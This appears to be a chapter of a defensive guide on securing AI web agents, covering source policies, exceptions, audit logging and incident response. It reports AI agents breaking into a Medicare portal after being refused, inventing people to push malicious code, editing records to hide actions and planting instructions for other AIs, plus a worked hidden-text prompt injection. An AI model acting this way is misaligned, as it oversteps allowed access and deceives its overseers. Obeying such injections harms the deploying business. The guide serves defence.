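Some facts have no independent source. The seller's description may be the only evidence that a kettle can run all day in a hotel breakfast room, so the buyer might order one and test it. Endorsement can also stop an agent from finishing harmless work. Seip and colleagues' system completed about half of 99 ordinary web tasks, compared with more than 90% for an unprotected agent, partly because it could not verify information the tasks needed. The distributor therefore requires a second route only for new bank details, new suppliers and email addresses that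 will receive company data.

### What code can enforce

Code can control which tools an agent has, which sites it can contact, which row its session falls under, how long a memory lasts and what format a field must have. It can also stop the agent from sending most forms by blocking requests that submit data. This relies on the web convention that opening a link changes nothing on the site. Villa and colleagues also assume that sites follow this convention, but a badly built site could still accept an enquiry through an ordinary link.

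Other rules depend on a model to apply them. On an unfamiliar page, a model may have to decide which parts are reviews, and the mail reader needs judgement to extract the right quantity from a rambling email. A model may also fail to follow an instruction to ignore commands in reviews, however firmly the deployer words it.

In *WebMCP-Phalanx*, 42 of 80 attacks hidden in tools' results succeeded without a defence, and 38 succeeded when the model could see trust labels. Only two succeeded when code used fixed rules to strip down the content. Microsoft's FIDES and similar systems also use labels, but they have code act on them.

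A label inside the content is weaker still, because an attacker can write it. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) compares such claims to a forged email header and argues that proof has to come from outside the message, such as from a digital signature. An email that claims to come from the head of purchasing therefore stays in the email row.

In its advice for agents that use website tools, Google lists telling the model to heed the `untrustedContentHint` label as a deterministic guardrail. The model can disregard that instruction, so a deployer should not count it as an enforced rule.

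### Allowlists and blocklists

The main objection to allowlists is that approved sites also publish strangers' text. Chen and colleagues, who developed IPI-proxy, note that an attacker only needs to edit a wiki page, post a comment or control a third-party widget on one of those sites. The objection is correct if a deployer uses the list to decide what an agent should believe or obey.

An allowlist is more useful for limiting where an agent can log in, submit forms and send data. Malicious instructions in a review on a supplier's website cannot make the agent enter data on the attacker's site if code blocks that site. The attacker may still get data out through a form or public comment on an approved site, so the policy also restricts actions there.

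Nikolić and colleagues cite an estimate that 3,000 domains account for half of all internet traffic, which suggests that a manageable list of domains could cover much everyday browsing. The list would help less with tasks that depend on less-visited sites, such as finding a cheaper kettle from a small wholesaler.

Blocklists let too much through, because an attacker can register a new domain that no list contains or use a legitimate site that nobody wants to block. A blocklist is still an easy way to avoid known scam sites, and the distributor can subscribe to one for the research agent. Blocking internal systems by default is safer than listing each one the agent never needs, such as payroll, because new systems are then blocked from the first day.

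### An exception from request to expiry

A policy this strict will sometimes block useful work. Only the person who owns the risk can grant an exception, which means the head of finance for payments and the head of purchasing for everything else. Nobody can approve their own request. Each exception names one source, one agent and the permitted actions, and lasts no longer than two weeks. IT staff can cancel it at any time. No exception can let an agent change bank details or let the research agent see negotiated prices.

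Suppose a hotel needs a particular kettle by the end of the month and the contracted suppliers have run out. A wholesaler without a contract may have it, but shows its stock only to customers who log in.

On Monday morning, the buyer asks for the research agent to log in to the wholesaler's site for a month, check the stock each day and reserve 40 kettles when they arrive. The buyer also wants the agent to remember the wholesaler as a backup supplier.

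On Monday afternoon, the head of purchasing asks who can write on the site. The wholesaler can, and customers can post questions under each product. She approves daily stock checks until 5 p.m. on Friday of the following week. The agent gets a new account with no saved card, in a session that blocks every other site, and code hides the customers' questions from it. The agent may fill in the reservation form with a product code and a quantity, but the buyer has to submit it.

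She refuses the request about memory, because the note would remain there after the exception ended. Before anyone creates the account, a colleague finds the wholesaler in a trade association's directory, calls the number listed there and confirms the web address.

On Wednesday, the kettles come into stock. The agent fills in the form, and the buyer checks the quantity on the wholesaler's page before submitting the form.

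On Thursday, the wholesaler's login page redirects to a domain that isn't in the exception, so code stops the session. The buyer asks to add the domain. The colleague calls the wholesaler again and learns that it has moved its logins to an outside provider. The head of purchasing adds the new domain to the exception but leaves its end date unchanged.

At 5 p.m. on Friday of the following week, code disables the agent's login, deletes the browser profile and returns the wholesaler's site to the row for open search results. The buyer wants to keep checking the site for other products, which requires a new request. Because this would be the second request for the same wholesaler, the head of purchasing must first decide whether to offer the wholesaler a contract.

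## Logging what an agent read and did

Some attacks and mistakes will get past a source policy, so the deployer needs records of what the agent did. On 18 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing opened non-public files on an Australian government website. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the events using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, first failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it read parts of internal program files,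 obtained a list of files and created a small test file.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government did not believe the agent had reached personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI began reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public mailbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff there found the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

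Services Australia had not detected the intrusion on its own and didn't know there was anything to look for. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the government's investigation will examine why the agency missed it. OpenAI had records of the agent's run but took almost two months to find the intrusion in them.

### Unsanctioned actions in a British test

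The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found within days that its own agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

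The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general network monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, then searched the records of all the runs for similar behaviour.

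AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the models' safeguards, so its results don't show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. Neither case involved a known prompt injection, but a deployer investigating a hijacked agent would need the same kinds of records.

### What a record must answer

These investigations suggest six questions that a log should answer about every action.

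- **Who asked, and for what?** In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. Investigators need the exact request to separate a bad instruction from bad behaviour.
- **Which agent and version acted?** AISI could trace 17 of the 19 actions to one model and disable internal access to the most capable ones.
- **What did it read?** OpenAI's statement about patient records is only as good as its record of what the agent opened.
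- **Which rule allowed the action?** AISI's agents reached the internet because the institute had permitted it, so the remedy was to change the rule. If a rule had blocked access and failed, the remedy would have been to repair it.
- **Who approved it?** The answer should include what the person saw at the time.
- **What changed?** The agents left a test file in one case and online accounts in the other, and somebody had to find and remove them.

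### A hijacked order and its record

Suppose the distributor's redesigned system holds a draft order for 40 K20 kettles. The mail reader opens an email saying that the supplier has replaced the K20 with the K25 at the same price. Hidden white text in the email tells AI assistants to enter a quantity of 400.

The mail reader obeys. Two buyers see the larger quantity, assume that the new model has a minimum order, and accept the change. This is the log record for the ordering agent's next action:

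| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record and time | 48213; 13 October 2026, 09:41:07 UTC |
| Previous record | Fingerprint of record 48212 |
| Requester and request | Buyer 07; "update open orders from supplier emails", chosen from a form |
| Agent and version | Ordering agent 2.3; model release 0926; instructions version 14 |
| Account | The ordering agent's own, which can only create and edit drafts |
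| Material read | Draft order 1187; fixed fields from the mail reader's record 48207 |
| Original source | Email 8841, labelled "inbound email"; the sender's full address; the email's fingerprint and the location of a stored copy |
| Values received | Product K25; quantity 400 |
| Action requested | Replace the product and quantity in draft 1187 |
| Rule and decision | Source policy version 6, email rule; allowed after two approvals because the quantity more than doubled |
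| Approvals | Buyer 07 at 09:36 and Buyer 12 at 09:40; a stored copy of each screen |
| Change | From 40 K20 at £14.20 (£568) to 400 K25 at £14.20 (£5,680) |
| Result | Accepted; purchasing system transaction 77310 |
| Agent's stated reason, unverified | "Applied the accepted supplier change" |

A fingerprint here is a short code calculated from a file or record. Any alteration to the contents changes the code.

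Buyer 07 approves the finished order that afternoon. The next day, the supplier's confirmation reaches the warehouse, which has no room for 400 kettles. An investigator can now work backwards:

1. Order 1187 in the purchasing system lists transaction 77310, which leads to record 48213. The quantity rose before the order left the company, so the supplier did not change it.
2. The record leads to the mail reader's record and the stored email. The log keeps the text as the model received it and the screen as the buyers saw it. Only the model's text contains the instruction about 400 kettles.
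3. The sender's address differs by one letter from the supplier's address in the contact book.
4. The approvals show that both buyers saw the new quantity. The approval rule worked as written, but the people applying it missed the problem.
5. A search for the same sender finds a second altered draft, order 1190, which nobody has approved yet.

The record also helps rule out other causes. If the text given to the mail reader had contained no instruction about quantity, the mail reader would have made its own mistake. If the mail reader had reported 40 but the draft had said 400, the fault would lie in the ordering agent or the code between them.

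A log containing only "ordering agent updated draft 1187" would have looked normal. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of this in its example of a compromised procurement agent. Because the agent has a trusted identity, its audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

### Where to record

No single part of the system can supply the whole record.

| Place | What it can record | What it misses |
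|---|---|---|
| Agent program | The request, the text the model received, proposed actions and refusals | Anything that bypasses the program |
| Browser | Final addresses, redirects, submitted forms and the page as displayed | Why the agent acted |
| Network | Every server contacted and how much data left | The contents of encrypted traffic, unless the company decrypts it, and agents that run on a vendor's servers |
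| Destination service | What changed and which account changed it | What the agent had read elsewhere |

In AISI's case, network monitoring showed unusual traffic, but the agents' transcripts were needed to explain it. The transcripts alone would not have been enough, because nobody was watching them as the agents worked.

The distributor can connect the four logs by giving each task a number and attaching it to every record. Its own purchasing system can store that number with each transaction. Suppliers' websites will not store it, so the investigator has to match their records by times, addresses and accounts.

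### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its log can hide what it did, whether an attacker has hijacked it or it is pursuing a goal too persistently. When people publicly challenged the malicious code in AISI's test, the agent edited its earlier activity on a public website to make it look harmless. An agent with access to its own log files could do the same to them.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them. The agent program can still report events by sending them to a collector on another machine, which accepts new records but offers no way to change or remove old ones.

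The "previous record" field contains the fingerprint of the record before it, so changing record 48207 would break its match with the fingerprint in record 48208. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint. To detect that, the distributor copies the newest fingerprint to a separate system every hour.

The distributor compares logs from different places to find events that the agent program never reported, which fingerprints cannot detect. If the network log shows 14 requests from the research agent and the agent program reported 11, somebody needs to account for the other three.

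Logs also contain the hostile text that agents read. If the company uses a language model to search the logs, that text could steer the model. One of AISI's agents planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to find them. A model that reviews logs should therefore have no tools, and staff should see its findings as plain text.

### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

An agent's explanation of its own actions can be false, because the model generates it in the same way as any other text. If an investigator asks why the mail reader reported a quantity of 400, the answer might be that the supplier had raised its minimum order, although the email contained no minimum. An injection can also influence the explanation. The EchoLeak email included an instruction for Copilot never to mention the email, and Trail of Bits' planted text included a cover story about butterflies for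 agents to use.

Reasoning that a model writes while it works is more useful but can also mislead. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs and found three in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. In one, Mythos 5 wrote that it was on the live internet and that its actions would be a real attack, but then reasoned that it was still in a simulation and carried on. A reader who saw only the later reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the model had treated the run as a simulation throughout.

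Even with full transcripts, AISI could not determine when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The log should therefore keep the agent's stated reasons in a separate field, marked as unverified. These reasons can help investigators decide where to look, and a mismatch between them and the recorded actions is a warning sign.

### Standard formats and browser exports

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the records that programs produce as they run, includes conventions for generative AI that give common names to the model, the agent, the conversation and each tool call. This lets a deployer combine records from different vendors' software. The conventions leave out the text of prompts and replies unless developers turn it on. The versions published in 2025 had no dedicated fields for the rule that allowed an action, the person who approved it, or the values before and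 after a change.

PROV, an older standard from the web standards body W3C, is a way to record what each item was derived from and who was responsible. It is well suited to recording the link between the email and the order, but has no specific fields for models or tool calls. The distributor could use OpenTelemetry's field names where they exist and add its own fields for the rest.

Commercial AI browsers vary in what administrators can export, and vendors change this often. Managed versions of Chrome can send security events, such as blocked transfers and visits to flagged sites, to a company's monitoring system. These events help show where the browser went, but not which sentence on a page led the agent there. The list of steps Chrome shows its user has a similar gap.

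Before buying a product, a deployer can test its logging by having the agent read a page with a planted sentence, fill in a form and try to open a forbidden site. A colleague who did not watch then tries to answer the six questions using only the exported log. If the colleague cannot tell what the agent read, the product is unsuitable for tasks where the company might have to investigate a loss.

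### Detection rules and their false alarms

Code that checks logs while the agent is working can catch problems sooner. AISI concluded that monitoring designed for its test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour earlier. The NCSC's technology chief, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, also warned against relying on detection after an incident.

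| Rule | Common false alarms | Attacks it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Three refused actions in one session | Expired logins, faulty websites, changed page layouts | An injection that works the first time |
| A new domain after the agent has read sensitive data | Payment providers, login services, a new supplier | Data sent through a familiar domain |
| An action unrelated to the request | Closing a cookie banner, checking delivery terms | A harmful action that fits the task |
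| Model's text contains instructions that the displayed page does not | Menus, image descriptions, text for screen readers | Visible injections and false facts |

David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an injection, so repeated failed calls can reveal an attack early. They can also reveal an agent that keeps trying after being refused. Albanese said the Medicare portal had repeatedly told the agent "no". The distributor can reduce false alarms by counting only refusals of permission, not missing pages or timeouts. But an attacker who has practised on their own copy of the agent may produce no failures.

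**New domains.** A rule that flags new domains would have missed Brave's attack, because the agent posted the stolen code on Reddit, which was already open. Similarly, EchoLeak used a Microsoft domain. The rule works best when an agent's design makes contact with new domains rare. The distributor's ordering agent, for example, should contact only the purchasing system, so any other destination is a reason to stop it immediately.

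**Unrelated actions.** When users choose a request from a form, code can compare each action with a fixed list. Updating orders from emails, for example, never requires a search of payroll records. Free-text requests need a model to judge which actions are relevant, and it will flag some relevant actions and miss some unrelated ones. The change to 400 kettles would pass either check because changing orders was the task.

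A low rate of false alarms can still produce too much work. Suppose the distributor's agents run 2,000 tasks a week and each of the four rules wrongly flags 1% of them. That makes 80 false alarms a week, or more than 13 hours of work at ten minutes each. If a real attack occurs once a quarter, staff will see about 1,000 false alarms for each real attack.

The response should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Code can pause a session when an agent tries to send data to a new domain, because a person can let the session resume within a minute. An apparently unrelated click on a public page can wait for a daily review. The distributor should run each rule for a few weeks without letting it stop anything, then replay the kettle attack with invented data to check that at least one rule catches it.

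### How much to keep, and for how long

A log of everything the model reads grows quickly, because the program resends the whole context window at each step. If a task has 30 steps and each adds 20 kilobytes of text, storing the full window every time takes 20 × (1 + 2 + … + 30), or 9,300 kilobytes. Storing each new piece once takes 600 kilobytes. The log can then list the fingerprints of the pieces in each window, in order, so an investigator can rebuild exactly what the model read.

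The Medicare case is a guide to how long to keep this material. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident 55 days after the intrusion, and Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability 89 days after it. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no logs of the intrusion left to examine at either point. The distributor might keep full text and screenshots for 120 days, and the short action records for a year because disputes over invoices can arise late. Once an incident begins, staff suspend deletion of everything connected with it.

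Passwords, login cookies and one-time codes should never enter the log. A filter can replace each one with a fingerprint calculated with a secret key, so an investigator can still see when the same password appeared in two places. An ordinary fingerprint would not protect a six-digit code, because an attacker could calculate the fingerprints of all one million possibilities. The filter also has to cover web addresses, which sometimes contain login tokens, and screenshots, which are harder to clean.

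The log is a valuable target. The distributor's redesign keeps negotiated prices away from the agent that reads strangers' web pages, but a shared log would hold both the prices and that agent's records. No working agent should be able to read the log, and the collector should store each agent's records separately.

A full log affects employees' privacy because it records what each buyer asked for, how quickly they approved it and what suppliers wrote to them. If the agent runs in an employee's everyday browser, the log may also include a medical appointment or a message from a union. Giving the agent a separate browser keeps most of this personal information out of the log. EU and UK data protection law requires a lawful basis for such monitoring and forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary.

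The distributor's records use labels such as "Buyer 07". The list of names is stored elsewhere, and two people must agree to open it. Managers can, without identifying individual buyers, check whether the group ever rejects a proposed change. The company should tell staff what it records and should not use approval times to rate their performance. Buyers who expect punishment for a mistaken approval may be slow to report one, and an early report could save the company more than the log does.

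### The first hour of an incident

In the kettle case, the hour starts when the warehouse questions the supplier's confirmation. The distributor needs a named person on call who can take the first steps without waiting for permission.

1. **Stop (first 5 minutes).** The person on call pauses all three agents with a switch that the agents cannot control. A buyer phones the supplier, on the number already on file, and asks it not to dispatch the kettles. Staff also suspend the automatic clean-up between sessions, which would delete downloads and browser profiles that the investigation needs.
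2. **Revoke (by minute 15).** IT staff disable the agents' accounts, end their open sessions and cancel their access tokens. Changing a password alone may leave an existing session running. They also look for accounts the agents created, since later agents in AISI's test found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.
3. **Preserve (by minute 30).** They copy the four logs, the original email and the current state of the agents' machines to storage that only investigators can open. If a vendor hosts any part of the system, they ask it in writing to keep its records too.
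4. **Trace (by minute 50).** One person works back from order 1187 to the email. Another works forward from the email to everything the agents did after reading it, including anything they saved in memory. This finds the altered draft of order 1190. A full search takes longer, and AISI's took days.
5. **Notify (by minute 60).** The head of purchasing, who owns the risk, gets a short account of what is known and what is not. The real supplier learns that somebody is imitating its address, and other buyers learn what the email looks like.

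If an agent exposes personal data, UK and EU companies generally have 72 hours after learning of the breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If an agent breaks into someone else's system, the owner needs to know quickly because only the owner can check the damage and fix the vulnerability.

OpenAI said it was slow to tell Australia because it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. A mistaken warning wastes the recipient's time, but a first notice can list the time, the system and the suspected actions, and leave the rest for later. The sender should also use a named contact or a phone call and get confirmation that somebody has read the notice.

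At the time, AI companies could decide whether to report such a breach. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the Australian government has since accepted a recommendation to make reporting mandatory and plans to introduce legislation in 2027. The distributor also has to be ready to receive such a warning, so it should publish a security contact and have someone check the mailbox several times a day, including at weekends.
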